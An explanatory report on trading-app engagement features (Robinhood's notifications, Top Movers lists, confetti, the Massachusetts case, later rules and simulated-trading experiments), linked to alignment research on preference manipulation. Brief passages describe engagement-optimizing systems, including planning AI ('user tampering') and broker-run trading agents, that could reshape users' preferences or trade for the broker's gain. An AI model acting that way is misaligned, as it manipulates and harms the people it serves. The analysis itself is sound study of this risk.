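# How optimizing systems change what their users choose and want: evidence from trading apps and AI alignment research

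## Trading app features, choices and preferences

Trading apps let ordinary people buy and sell stocks, options, cryptocurrencies and similar products from a phone, usually without paying a commission. Robinhood is the best-known American example. For several years regulators and economists have studied whether the design of these apps leads customers to trade more than they otherwise would. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have studied a related problem, often in recommender systems, which choose which items to show each user. A recommender system trained to maximize engagement (clicks, visits, time spent or, on a trading app, trades) has an incentive to change its users' preferences, as *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) points out.

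Researchers who study trading apps and those who study AI alignment can both measure what people do much more easily than what people want. A preference is a person's ranking of options, which is distinct from what the person notices, believes or does on impulse. Someone can therefore start trading ten times as often without any change in their preferences.

### How a commission-free broker earns money

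A commission is a fee the customer pays the broker on each trade. In *Ensuring Digital Engagement Practices Responsibly Expand Investment Opportunities*, the legal scholar James Fallows Tierney (2023) told an advisory committee of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, that many American discount brokers had cut stock commissions to zero to compete and then needed other income.

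An important part of that other income is payment for order flow. When a customer taps "buy", the broker sends the order to a market maker, a trading firm that buys and sells from its own account and earns the spread, the small gap between its buying and selling prices. The market maker then gives the broker part of the spread. According to Tierney, market makers want these orders because ordinary investors seldom know more than the market makers do about where a price is heading, which makes them safer to trade against.

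The payment per trade is small. Robinhood's *Held NMS Stocks and Options Order Routing Public Report* (2026) lists five market makers that paid between 54 and 78 cents per hundred shares in January 2026 for market orders (instructions to trade at once at the best available price) in the large companies of the S&P 500 index. Those figures include only the 80% that Robinhood's clearing affiliate passes to the brokerage, so the full payments were roughly 68 to 97 cents. If the full payment is 80 cents, a customer who buys a hundred shares and holds them all year brings in 80 cents, while one who buys a hundred every Monday and sells them every Friday brings in about $83.

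SEC examiners have observed a potential tradeoff between such payments and the price the customer gets. Robinhood (2026) reports this observation in its disclosures and says it believes the payments do not interfere with best execution.

Trades of all kinds produced 59% of Robinhood's revenue in 2025 and 61% in the third quarter of 2026. The annual figures below come from *Note 5*, the revenue note in the company's 2025 annual report, and the quarterly ones from EconoTimes' *Robinhood Sets Revenue Record as Third-Quarter Profit Falls 14%* (2026).

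| Source of revenue | 2025, $ million | July–September 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Options trades | 1,123 (25%) | 399 (28%) |
| Cryptocurrency trades | 901 (20%) | 120 (8%) |
| Stock trades | 302 (7%) | 121 (8%) |
| Event contracts and other trades | 302 (7%) | 227 (16%) |
| Interest, subscriptions and other | 1,845 (41%) | 557 (39%) |
| Total | 4,473 | 1,424 |

Stocks, the product most people associate with Robinhood, are a minor source of its revenue. Options, which give the holder the right to buy or sell shares at a set price, bring in more than three times as much. Event contracts, which pay out if a specified event happens, such as a candidate winning an election, brought in $173 million in the 2026 quarter, more than six times as much as a year earlier. In the past, Robinhood has relied on Kalshi and other firms to run the back end of that business and shared the revenue with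 them, according to Fortune (2026).

The remaining two fifths depends less directly on activity. Some of it is still tied to trading, because customers take out margin loans to buy securities. Those loans earned $573 million in interest in 2025. But Robinhood also earns money on customers who don't trade. Robinhood's *Form 10-Q* (2026) describes a "cash sweep" that moves uninvested cash into partner banks, and the company keeps the difference between the interest rate the banks pay and the rate it gives customers. The sweep earned $229 million in 2025, and subscriptions to the premium tier, Robinhood Gold, earned $179 million. Active customers are generally worth more to the company than idle ones, which gives it a motive to encourage trading, whether or not its design choices succeed in doing so.

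### Notifications, confetti and lists

Research on trading apps has repeatedly examined push notifications, curated lists and confetti. Massachusetts securities regulators cited all three in a 2020 complaint against Robinhood. A push notification is a message that appears on the phone while the app is closed, for instance to report that a stock has fallen sharply. A curated list is a short set of investments that the app chooses and orders, such as Robinhood's "Top Movers". Confetti is an animation that falls down the screen after a trade. The notification brings a person into the app, the list narrows what she looks at there, and the confetti rewards her after she trades.

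More than one company uses these features. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority asked several firms to demonstrate their apps, and its researchers Hayes, O'Neill and colleagues (2022) described what they found in *Gaming trading*. The features included confetti and celebratory messages, frequent notifications of market news, prices flashing red and green, and lists of the stocks that had moved most in 24 hours. Some apps also filled in a high amount by default when a customer went to invest or borrow.

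The SEC calls such features *digital engagement practices*, meaning design features or techniques that engage retail investors (individuals investing their own money) on a digital platform, whether or not the firm intended them to. The Ontario Securities Commission (OSC), a Canadian regulator, adopted this definition and sorted the techniques into categories in *Digital Engagement Practices in Retail Investing* (2022). One category is *gamification*, the use of game elements such as points, badges, leaderboards or confetti outside games. Notifications belong to another, which the OSC calls attention-inducing prompts. A list of the most-traded stocks combines such a prompt with a social norm, since it also shows what other people are doing. Of the three central features, only confetti is gamification, so a rule against gamification alone would not cover notifications or most-traded lists.

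The term "digital engagement practice" covers both a scratch card that pays a random prize and a progress bar for retirement savings. The OSC expects that the same techniques could encourage people to deposit more, diversify or finish a course on investing. Knowing that a feature is a digital engagement practice is therefore not enough to judge whether it does harm.

### What "optimizing" means

An optimizing system is a product, algorithm or design process that people or software repeatedly adjust to increase a chosen metric. It need not involve AI. Suppose a broker wants more customers to open its app after a price move. Its designers write two notifications, one that gives the size of the fall and another that also says "see why". In an A/B test, software sends each version to a random half of 200,000 customers. If 4.0% open the app after the first message and 4.6% after the second, the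 designers keep the second and test it against a third the following week. Because customers are assigned at random, the difference between the two rates is a fair estimate of the wording's effect. The designers don't need to know why the wording worked, and after fifty such rounds the app may influence its customers in ways that no designer intended.

An algorithm can take over choosing which messages to send each customer. It tries a variety, records who responds to which, and gradually sends each customer more of what has worked on her and on people like her, while occasionally trying something else. One customer might end up with alerts about falling stocks at lunchtime, and another with news of what other users are buying. Tierney worries far more about an app learning which prompts get him to trade, and sending him more of them, than about confetti. He was describing a type of software,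 not reporting on a particular broker's.

In both cases the target is behavior. One message may raise trading because it contains useful news, another because it reaches people when they are bored, a third because over some months it gives them a taste for risk. If all three raise trading equally, the process scores them equally. (Alignment researchers ask whether a system that plans ahead would favor the third kind, a possibility they call user tampering.)

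### One investor, five explanations

Denise, an invented customer, opens an account in January with $4,000. She puts it in an index fund, which holds a small piece of the whole market, and trades about once a month. She leaves the notifications on. By June she is making twelve trades a month, mostly in stocks from the app's list of big movers. The broker's records show the twelve trades exactly, but at least five different changes in Denise could explain them.

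Denise's attention may have shifted. She can only buy the stocks she notices among the thousands available, so a list of ten movers strongly influences which ones she considers. Tierney calls the result "attention-induced noise trading" and thinks regulators should worry about it most, because people would not have made these trades unprompted.

Alternatively, Denise's beliefs may have changed. She may now expect a stock that rose today to rise tomorrow, or a few lucky trades may have persuaded her that she has a talent for trading. The OSC lists overconfidence among the possible effects of these techniques. Denise would still want what she wanted in January, more money at a tolerable risk, but she would have a new opinion about how to get it. Beliefs and preferences are easy to confuse, and Ashton and Franklin concede that much of the literature on "preference manipulation" is partly about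 beliefs.

Trading may also have become easier. Commissions, forms, phone calls and waiting used to discourage frequent trading. Now that these are gone and the app fills in an amount, Denise may be making trades that she would always have thought worthwhile, but not enough to justify the effort.

A fourth explanation is impulse. She sees the confetti, feels lucky, buys something else within a minute, and regrets it by evening. The OSC describes this as a psychological "hot" state. It can recur twelve times a month without changing how she ranks her options when calm.

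Last, Denise's preferences may have changed. If so, given the same information, the same effort and a quiet evening to think it over, she would now choose the volatile stock over the index fund, or an hour of trading over an hour of television, when in January she would not have. That would not be irrational, since Tierney counts fun and excitement among the ordinary reasons people trade. It is also hard to tell when such a preference began. Denise may have always enjoyed gambling but never had a cheap way to do it, in which case the app let her act on a preference she already had.

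These explanations can all be true at once, but the app may also have played no part. People who like trading tend to pick apps built for it, which researchers call self-selection. Markets also have busy periods. Tensions in the Middle East spurred trading on brokerage platforms generally in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Robinhood's quarterly profit falls as softer crypto activity outweighs robust trading*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

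### Telling the explanations apart

Economists usually infer preferences from choices. If Denise buys the volatile stock instead of the index fund, she has a *revealed preference* for the stock. Her *stated preference* is what she reports when asked, for example that she wants steady savings for retirement. A *meta-preference* is a preference about which preferences to have, or about how they may be changed. Ashton and Franklin give the example of a person who enjoys a film but wishes they didn't. They define preference more broadly than a ranking, to include automatic and unconscious liking, so Denise's impulses would also count as preferences under their definition.

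Researchers could watch what she does once the features are gone, watch her on another platform, or ask her what she wants. The five explanations predict roughly the following.

| What changed | The app drops the list, alerts and confetti | She moves to a plain platform | Someone asks what she wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Trading falls | Trading falls | Same goals as in January |
| Beliefs | Trading continues until results change her mind | Trading continues | Same goals, rosier forecasts |
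| Effort | Little change while trading stays easy | Trading falls if orders take longer | Same goals |
| Passing impulse | Trading falls | Trading falls | Same goals, some regret |
| Preference | Trading continues | Trading continues | Trading itself ranks higher |

Removing the features is the cleanest of these, provided that a comparable group keeps them. Otherwise, a drop in trading during a calm month in the markets could be mistaken for an effect of the removal. If Denise goes on trading, a new belief or habit would explain it as well as a new preference would. If she stops, her preferences may still have changed, because she may have come to enjoy chasing the day's big movers in particular, and the app no longer lists them.

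Tracking a customer who moves to another platform shows whether her trading behavior persists. But that behavior could reflect beliefs she brought with her, or the new platform's own prompts and shortcuts, rather than a changed preference. Customers also choose when and where to move, and someone who leaves a busy app for a plain one has probably already decided to trade less.

Asking a user is the only direct way to tell whether her goal or her forecast has changed. Ashton and Franklin list several familiar weaknesses of this method, including that people misreport their preferences and that their answers shift with the wording of the question. A person who has made twelve trades this month also has a reason to say she likes trading.

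Researchers could also ask whether Denise endorses the change. One user told Hayes and colleagues of an "addiction habit" that would keep them on the app all the time, and said of the notifications that "it is better I turn them off". An answer like that suggests that the user's behavior conflicted with what they wanted on reflection, which fits impulse better than a settled preference. It doesn't prove that the cause was impulse, because people can disapprove of preferences they do have, as the reluctant film fan disapproves of enjoying the film.

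Whether a person endorses a preference also involves several questions. Ashton and Franklin distinguish a person's attitude to a present liking from the wish to have or lose it in future. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, while someone with a guilty pleasure may be content to keep it. They separately consider how a person views the process of change, since people generally welcome changes they bring about through their own learning and object to changes someone else engineers. Denise might be glad that she enjoys trading and still resent how she came to enjoy it.

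Whatever Denise replies, she will be answering with the preferences she has in June. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable than preferences, but they acknowledge that a recommender system could change those too, in which case her approval would itself be a product of the app. Researchers could avoid this by asking her in January which changes she would accept, although she may have little idea then of what she could come to enjoy.

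## Company documents, complaints and rules

On December 16, 2020, the Massachusetts securities regulator accused Robinhood of using its app to draw inexperienced customers into frequent trading. The case lasted three years, and its documents describe in unusual detail how the company tried to keep customers active. They are better evidence of what Robinhood built than of how it affected those customers.

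### The Massachusetts complaint

The Massachusetts Securities Division's *Administrative Complaint* (2020) covered outages, lax approval of options trading and the design of Robinhood's app. The division's argument about design began with payment for order flow, which earns Robinhood money on each extra trade. The division alleged that the company used "gamification" to get customers to open the app more often and trade more. It used the word loosely, to cover push notifications as well as confetti.

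Two of the notifications went to customers who had not yet traded. One began "Choosing stocks is hard", added a flexed-biceps emoji, and suggested starting with the stocks whose prices were changing the most. Tapping it opened the Top Movers list. The other was for people who couldn't decide what to buy, and led to a list of the 100 most popular stocks on Robinhood. Customers who owned stocks received daily alerts about changes in the value of those stocks.

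The app had thirty lists, on themes such as banking and cannabis, and new customers also saw a "first list" of popular stocks on the home screen. The division compared Robinhood to a broker who hands a customer a list of securities, pretends to be surprised when the customer buys one, and then denies having recommended anything. The division also alleged that a confetti animation appeared each time a customer made a trade.

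In October 2019, Robinhood announced a cash management service with a waitlist. Customers could move up the list by tapping a picture of a debit card, up to 1,000 times a day, and those who stayed away moved down. Customers who reached the daily limit saw the message "out of taps today! Come back tomorrow if you're feeling tappy." A price alert may be useful to someone who owns the stock, but tapping a picture gives the customer no information, and the feature had no obvious purpose except to encourage daily visits. The waitlist is the best evidence in the complaint that Robinhood sometimes pursued engagement for its own sake, although the tapping involved no trades.

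The division relied on account and trading records and on what customers could see in the app. It quoted no internal emails, design documents or test results. Its claim that Robinhood used these techniques to increase revenue was an inference from the company's business model. The inference is reasonable, but a memo from the product team would have been much stronger evidence.

Robinhood disagreed with the allegations and promised to defend itself vigorously, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood accused of manipulating customers by Massachusetts regulator*. In its formal response, the company argued that digital confetti is legal and that a first trade is "an important milestone to celebrate", especially for people the markets had excluded. The Associated Press quoted that response in a story that The Independent ran as *Robinhood cans the confetti, unveils new celebratory designs* (2021).

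### Is a list of stocks a recommendation?

Robinhood's main legal defense was that it is a "self-directed" broker, which carries out customers' orders and makes no recommendations. This mattered because Massachusetts had just begun to enforce a fiduciary rule, under which brokers who advise customers or make recommendations owe them the utmost care and loyalty. The Massachusetts Secretary of the Commonwealth's *Galvin Charges Robinhood Over Gamification and Options Trading* (2020) described the case as the first enforcement action under that rule. Robinhood had to consider whether volatile stocks suited a beginner if showing someone the Top Movers list counts as a recommendation, but not if the list is only information.

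In April 2021, Robinhood sued to overturn the rule. A lower court vacated it in March 2022, and the state's highest court reinstated it in August 2023, according to Barclay Damon's *Massachusetts High Court Ruling Raises Standard of Care Stakes for Broker-Dealers*. In *Robinhood Financial LLC vs. Secretary of the Commonwealth & another* (2023), Justice Wendlandt wrote that the state had authority to make the rule and that federal law did not displace it. The court did not decide whether Robinhood had made recommendations, because that was a factual dispute and the appeal raised only questions of law.

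The January 2024 settlement also left the question open. The Massachusetts Securities Division's *Consent Order* (2024) lists two violations, failure to observe high standards of commercial honor and failure to supervise. It does not list breach of the fiduciary rule, which had been a separate count in 2020. Robinhood neither admitted nor denied the facts about its app. It paid a $7.5 million fine, which also covered a 2021 data breach and so was not a penalty for the engagement features alone. A spokesperson rejected the premise that any part of the app was or ever had been "gamified", according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood to pay $7.5M to settle Massachusetts charges* (2024).

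By 2024, the division's account was milder and some of its factual claims were narrower. In 2020, it had accused Robinhood of using strategies to "manipulate" customers. In 2024, it faulted the company for not properly supervising its "features and prompts".

| Feature | Complaint, 2020 | Consent order, 2024 | Terms for Massachusetts customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confetti | After each trade | After a customer's first trade | No confetti, and no celebration tied directly to how often people trade |
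| Notifications leading to lists | Sent to customers who had not traded | Sent once, to some customers who had funded an account | None of this kind |
| Alerts about stocks the customer holds | Daily | Sent to certain customers about specific price changes | No specific restriction |
| Curated lists | Thirty, offered to everyone by default | A "First List" and a section of "Popular Lists" | Allowed, but lists based on Robinhood's data must say so |
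| Waitlist tapping | Up to 1,000 taps a day | Up to 1,000 taps a day | None |

Confetti could act as a repeated reward for trading if it appeared after every trade. Robinhood (2021), however, wrote that it used confetti for "firsts", such as a first trade or first steps with cash management, and for successful referrals of friends. If so, confetti is a poor explanation for why some customers traded dozens of times a day, because it would not have rewarded their later trades.

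Robinhood also agreed to remove emojis from messages about transactions and to stop using features that mimic games of chance. These terms ban particular features, so Robinhood can still test new messages and adopt whichever raise activity, as long as they don't resemble the banned features. The term that came closest to addressing the design process required an independent consultant to review the company's procedures for using lists and other engagement practices with inexperienced customers.

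### Why the confetti went

Robinhood introduced confetti in 2016. On March 31, 2021, three and a half months after the complaint, it announced that it would replace the confetti, and new animations did so during the following week. They still marked a first investment, a deposit or an upgrade to Robinhood Gold. Robinhood's head of design, Rich Bessel, described them to the Associated Press as "moments of pause, moments of understanding".

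Robinhood's announcement presented the change as a redesign and did not mention regulators, but Madhu Muthukumar, its senior director of product management, told the Associated Press that criticism of the confetti had distracted from the company's efforts to encourage new investors. Robinhood was also preparing to go public, which gave it another reason to avoid bad publicity.

Neither executive said whether the confetti had affected trading. Robinhood might have removed it because it had no effect, or because the criticism had come to outweigh its benefit to the company, so the removal is weak evidence either way.

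On April 5, 2021, Robinhood ended a digital "scratch-off" ticket that revealed a new customer's free stock. By January 2022, nine months after removing the confetti, it had also stopped the notifications that led users to Top Movers and the 100 most popular stocks. Those notifications were ridiculed less than the confetti, but they were more closely connected to what beginners bought.

### What the company has disclosed about engagement

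In its annual report for 2025, *Form 10-K* (2026), Robinhood warns shareholders that its growth depends on finding new products that win customers, keep them and "deepen their engagement". Engagement here can mean opening a retirement account as well as trading more.

The main performance measures in Robinhood's report to investors are funded customers, average revenue per user, net deposits, total assets and Gold subscribers. A customer counts as funded if she has a positive balance or has made a transaction in the past 45 days, so somebody who holds an index fund and never opens the app still counts. More trading would raise average revenue per user, but moving a retirement account to Robinhood would raise deposits and assets. The company's product teams may well use other measures.

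There is little public evidence about whether Robinhood tests its design, and the Massachusetts papers do not describe any A/B tests. The company probably does test it, since it takes design seriously. According to UC Davis, Robinhood called design "core" in a 2015 blog post after winning an Apple design award. The Massachusetts papers also contain little evidence of personalization. The list of the 100 most popular stocks was based on trading by all of Robinhood's customers, and the notifications that led to lists followed a simple event, such as funding an account, which a short program could detect without machine learning.

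There is no public evidence that any broker trains an algorithm on its customers' long-run engagement. Such an algorithm would choose today's message partly for its effect on trading weeks or months later, so it could benefit from changing what a customer wants. Brokers rarely publish what their software is designed to optimize, so they could be doing this privately.

### The industry's case

Robinhood's defenders argue that its design brings people into the markets who would otherwise have stayed out. In *Testimony of Vladimir Tenev* (2021), the company's co-founder and chief executive told Congress that Robinhood had removed traditional barriers by offering mobile trading with no commissions and no minimum balance. The Massachusetts regulators' own figures partly support him. About half of Robinhood's customers were first-time investors, and the median account held around $240. A $5 commission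 would take about 2% of such an account on each trade.

Robinhood (2023) made a similar argument about attention in a letter to state regulators, writing that customers who are more involved in their finances, pay attention to their assets and learn about investing are better equipped to reach their goals. The company was objecting to a model rule that would have broadened the meaning of "recommendation" and, in its view, imposed impossible burdens on brokers. Baiju Bhatt, the other co-founder, had gone further in 2017, claiming that people using Robinhood save more than they otherwise would, though UC Davis reports no comparison with similar people who did not use it.

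The strength of this argument depends on what customers would have done without the app. Chester Spatt, a finance professor at Carnegie Mellon, told the Associated Press that active trading may be worse in the long run than holding a cheap index fund but can still be better than leaving money in a savings account. So even a rather distracting app might be an improvement for someone who would otherwise have kept her money in the bank, but probably not for Denise, the invented customer who already held an index fund.

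The argument is stronger for some features than for others. Zero commissions and the ability to buy a dollar's worth of a stock clearly lower the cost of starting. So do recurring investments, which Robinhood offers to people who want to buy on a schedule. It is less clear that a beginner needs a list of the day's biggest movers. Writing for the *Yale Law Journal*, Tierney and Langvardt report developers' view that engagement features make investing more fun and approachable, but respond that the same features encourage risky trading by appealing to impulse rather than deliberation. Both claims could be true, and a company could test them by offering new customers cheap trading with and without the engagement features.

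### Rules since 2021

American federal law has the same gap that Robinhood relied on in Massachusetts. Under Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in 2019, a broker must act in a retail customer's best interest when it makes a recommendation. A prompt that gets people trading without recommending a security may fall outside the rule. In August 2021, the SEC asked the public for information about digital engagement practices, including how firms develop and test them. In a law review note on Robinhood, Petkov (2024) concluded that regulators would probably need to amend existing rules to restrict gamification.

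In July 2023, the SEC proposed a rule on "predictive data analytics". It would have covered technology that predicts or guides investors' behavior whenever a firm used it in dealing with them, even if the firm made no recommendation. The firm would have had to identify any conflict that put its own interest ahead of the investor's and eliminate it or neutralize its effect, not just disclose it. An algorithm that picked notifications to maximize trades would have been an obvious target, and regulators would not have needed to prove that it had changed anyone's preferences.

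Brokers and advisers objected that the definition could cover even ordinary tools such as spreadsheets. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025 and said any future rule would require a new proposal. That left Regulation Best Interest, which focuses on recommendations, as the main federal standard for how brokers treat retail customers.

The United Kingdom has a broader rule, the Consumer Duty, which since July 2023 has required financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and support customers in pursuing their financial objectives. These obligations apply to the design of an app even if the firm gives no advice. Firms must also monitor the outcomes their customers get, so a British broker should have some evidence about whether its notifications harm people, but the duty does not require it to publish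 that evidence. The Financial Conduct Authority, which enforces the duty, has run its own experiments and surveyed app users.

The European Union banned payment for order flow in 2024 but let member states that already allowed it exempt their domestic firms until June 30, 2026. Brokers there must also act in their clients' best interests. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in ways likely to cause significant harm. An accurate price alert is unlikely to fall under this prohibition. The prohibition also depends on whether the system impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, so it would be difficult to apply to software that gradually gave someone a taste for risk while keeping her well informed.

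Canadian discount brokers generally operate as "order-execution-only" dealers, which may not make recommendations, so whether a curated list counts as a recommendation matters as much there as in Massachusetts. The OSC has so far produced mainly definitions and research, including its own experiments. IOSCO, the organization of the world's securities regulators, issued a final report on digital engagement practices in May 2025, but it can't require its members to follow its guidance.

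### Prediction markets and AI agents

Most of these rules came from a debate about stocks. Robinhood's customers have since taken up event contracts, trading a record 16.4 billion of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Robinhood Event Contracts Reach 16.4 Billion as Crypto Volume Falls* (2026). Robinhood earned about one cent per contract.

Robinhood charges customers a commission on each event contract, so its income depends on activity even more visibly than in stock trading. Event contracts also expire, so a customer who enjoys betting on basketball has to buy a new one for the next game, while an investor can keep a share for thirty years. In its annual report, Robinhood describes a hub for sports, politics, economics and culture that lets customers "react to the event as it happens". It is also expanding this business through Rothera, a joint venture with the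 trading firm Susquehanna. In January 2026, Rothera bought 90% of a derivatives exchange, which it is developing into an independent exchange and clearinghouse for event contracts.

States and the industry disagree about whether sports contracts are gambling. Robinhood offers event contracts as derivatives supervised by the federal Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). New Jersey's gambling regulator sent a cease-and-desist letter calling the sports contracts "unlicensed sports wagering under state law", according to a summary of the company's risk factors in FootnoteFox's *Robinhood Markets, Inc. (HOOD)*. The CFTC had indicated that it lacked a legal justification for stopping the sports contracts. Robinhood warns shareholders that enforcement actions, lawsuits or changes in the law could prevent it from offering event contracts.

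The dispute is mostly about which government has authority, but the outcome affects how well the law protects customers from their own impulses. State gambling programs usually let people bar themselves from betting by joining a self-exclusion list, and securities law has no close equivalent. Someone who joins a list is acting on a meta-preference, because she expects to be tempted later and wants to stop herself from betting.

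Robinhood has also introduced agentic trading, in which AI software can place trades on a customer's behalf. It was one of 17 new products the company mentioned on its October 2026 earnings call, along with perpetual futures, which have no expiry date, and 24/7 stock trading. 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the call, adds that Robinhood wants to be the leading platform for active traders. The company also writes in its annual report that it expects to build "complex AI agents and AI-native advisory products".

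An agent doesn't need notifications to prompt it to trade, and confetti wouldn't affect it, so the important questions are what goal it pursues and who chose that goal. A broker that supplies the agent and earns money on every order has a reason to prefer one that trades often, just as it has a reason to prefer customers who do. The advisory products raise a different legal question. A broker that sells personalized advice can hardly claim to make no recommendations, so the defense that Robinhood used in Massachusetts would be of little help.

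### From intent to effect

Complaints and company filings are good sources on incentives and design, and they occasionally contain strong hints about intent, as with the waitlist. They are much weaker evidence of effects. The Massachusetts regulators claimed that Robinhood's techniques had "resulted in" heavy trading by inexperienced customers. They cited at least 241 customers with no investment experience who averaged five or more trades a day. One made 12,748 trades in just over six months, or about 92 a day. The 25 busiest made 125,790 trades between them.

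Robinhood had 486,598 accounts in Massachusetts alone, so even if all 241 customers lived there, they would represent about one account in 2,000. The regulators did not show how much similar people traded through brokers' apps without these features, and some of these customers may have chosen Robinhood because they already planned to trade all day for free. The count would also miss modest effects on ordinary customers, such as someone who went from one trade a month to three because of the alerts.

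If Robinhood had run an A/B test that withheld the Top Movers notification from a random half of its new customers, the results would show how much trading the notification caused, but not whether it changed what customers wanted. No such test is public, so regulators and academics have built imitation trading apps and run their own experiments.

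## Randomized experiments with simulated trading

In a simulated trading experiment, researchers build an imitation trading app and give each participant a small stake whose value depends on how they invest it. As in an A/B test, a computer randomly assigns each participant to a control group that uses a plain version of the app or to a group that uses a version with an added feature. The researchers also control the prices, so they can create a market where extra trading brings no benefit.

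The stakes are usually worth a few dollars at most, and sessions last between five minutes and an hour.

### Points and a list of popular stocks

In 2022, the Ontario Securities Commission (OSC) ran an experiment with 2,430 Canadians aged 18 to 65, just over half of whom held investments. Each participant received $10,000 in play money to divide among six stocks with invented names, whose prices followed those of real, very small technology companies. Participants could then trade without fees in each of seven simulated weeks. They earned about $1.00 for taking part and up to $1.70 more depending on their final balance.

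One group received 100 points for every purchase or sale. Since 1,200 points were worth one cent, even someone who traded every stock every week could earn only about eight cents from the points. This group averaged 25.5 trades, compared with 18.4 in the control group. After adjusting for age, income and other traits, the OSC estimated the increase at 39%.

The seven extra trades earned the average participant points worth about 0.6 cents. Trading was free, so collecting the points took only a few more taps and wasn't necessarily irrational. Participants may also have taken the points as a hint about what the researchers wanted them to do. The result is good evidence that nearly worthless points can increase trading when trades are free, but it doesn't show that people would give up money to collect them.

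Another group saw a list of three stocks, labeled as the most actively traded on the platform that week. They made 18.9 trades on average, which was not a statistically significant difference from the control group. But the listed stocks made up 50% of the value they bought and sold, compared with 44% in the control group, a relative increase of 14%. The OSC classed this result as exploratory, so it deserves less confidence than the result for points.

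The list therefore affected which stocks people traded but not how much they traded. That fits the attention explanation for Denise's trading, but it also fits a change in beliefs, since participants may have assumed that a popular stock was a good one. Neither the points nor the list changed how widely people spread their money, and final balances were similar in all three groups.

### Social feeds, copied trades and leaderboards

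The Ontario Securities Commission's *Gamification Revisited*, a 2024 follow-up, used a similar game to test social features on 3,509 people. Participants earned about $2.00 for taking part and up to $1.10 more for their results. One group saw a feed of invented posts, such as one saying that a stock called Boodl "has been killing it these last few weeks". Another saw a table of how many users had bought and sold each stock. A third could view and copy the trades of a "high performing" user, and a fourth saw a leaderboard ranking participants by weekly returns.

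The feed, the table and the high performer all promoted the same stocks in any given week. People who saw the feed did 12% more of their trading in the promoted stocks than the control group, and people who could copy trades did 18% more. The table had no significant effect. None of the three raised the number of trades, although the researchers had expected all of them to. The high performer made 22 trades and the control group averaged 18, but participants apparently copied some of the high performer's trades in place of their own. Participants also had to enter each copied trade by hand, whereas real platforms can copy trades automatically, so the researchers think they underestimated the effect of copy trading.

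Surprisingly, the table had no effect, even though the 2022 list had worked and both told people what others were trading. The researchers suggest that the table required more mental effort. The 2022 list singled out three stocks, while the table gave figures for all six and left participants to compare them. If so, a list like Top Movers influences people mainly because it narrows the choice for them. However, the two experiments recruited different people and differed in other ways, so this comparison is less reliable than one within a single experiment.

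The researchers had predicted that competition on the leaderboard would increase trading, but people who saw it made about 2.5 fewer trades than the control group, a drop of 14%. Those near the middle of the rankings traded more than those at the top or bottom. Because the researchers did not assign these positions at random, the pattern may reflect differences between the people who held them.

Copy trading may also lead people to take more risk. Broihanne (2023), in *Gamification and Copy Trading in Finance*, tested copy trading and several other features on 366 students in Strasbourg, with funding from France's financial markets regulator. Each student started with €22. In each of 16 rounds, they chose what share of their money to put in a risky asset, which had an equal chance of gaining 6% or losing 4%, and kept the rest in a safe account that paid nothing.

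After four rounds, students in the copy trading group learned who had earned the most and could copy that person's choices automatically. Over the next twelve rounds they put an average of 66% of their money in the risky asset, compared with 47% in the control group. Only about one in five chose to copy, and those who did not also took more risk than the control group, so seeing how well the leader had done may have been enough to increase risk-taking. But part of the gap existed before the feature appeared, when the copy trading group was investing 56% and the control group 50%.

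### Notifications and prizes when trading costs money

Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues (*Digital engagement practices*, 2024) ran an experiment for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) with 9,140 people, about half of whom used trading apps. Participants received 10,000 "experimental pounds", worth 50p in real money, and divided them among six companies and three funds. They then had five minutes to trade, and could switch at any time to a typing task that paid a penny for each short string of letters and numbers they copied correctly.

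All nine investments grew by an average of 4% a minute, but some were far more volatile than others. The researchers modeled the safest on a stock market index and the riskiest on a cryptocurrency. Past prices did not predict future ones, and every trade after the initial allocation incurred a 2% fee. The best plan was to invest everything at the start, make no further trades and spend the five minutes typing. Even so, people in the control group made 13.6 trades on average.

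Each of the other four groups saw one extra feature:

- **Push notifications** appeared every 15 seconds and stayed on the screen for ten. A typical one asked "Is it time to buy or sell?" and named a company whose price had moved. They also appeared during the typing task.
- **Points and a prize draw** began with a congratulatory message and 1,000 points. Each later purchase had a 70% chance of earning 1,000 more, and points improved a person's odds of winning £10. With so many participants, an average share in the draw was worth about a tenth of a penny.
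- **A leaderboard** showed the returns of top traders from an earlier pilot and let participants try to climb past them.
- **Flashing prices** flickered green with an upward arrow or red with a downward one.

The table shows the control group's averages and how much each other group differed from them. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Group | Trades | Share of trades in the riskiest investments | Share of final portfolio in the riskiest investments | Typing tasks completed |
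|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 13.6 | 36% | 30% | 15.1 |
| Notifications | +1.5* (11%) | +3.5 points* | +1.6 points | −3.8* |
| Points and prize draw | +1.6* (12%) | +2.0 points* | +1.6 points | −3.1* |
| Leaderboard | +0.6 | +1.8 points | +2.0 points | −2.2* |
| Flashing prices | 0.0 | −0.6 points | −0.4 points | −1.1* |

Points raised trading by 12%, much less than the 39% in Ontario. The researchers suggest that this is because their participants paid fees and the Canadians did not. That would fit the idea that many of the extra trades in Ontario happened because they were free. But 12% is still notable, since participants were paying to collect points worth almost nothing.

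The 11% figure for notifications does not measure how much a real broker's alerts increase trading. For two thirds of the session, participants had a message on the screen asking directly whether it was time to trade, and no broker would send alerts nearly that often. On the other hand, the participants had only 50p at stake and no relationship with the companies. Economists who study real accounts also find that people trade more after notifications, so at least the direction of the effect seems reliable.

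People who saw notifications or points made more of their trades in the riskiest investments, but they did not end up with significantly riskier portfolios. The researchers think these people may have been both buying and selling those investments more often. If notifications had given people a taste for risk, we would expect their final portfolios to be riskier. However, the estimated change in portfolio risk was positive for three of the four features, and a small increase could have gone undetected. The notifications also mentioned only medium- and high-risk companies, so they may have drawn attention to those companies without changing people's taste for risk.

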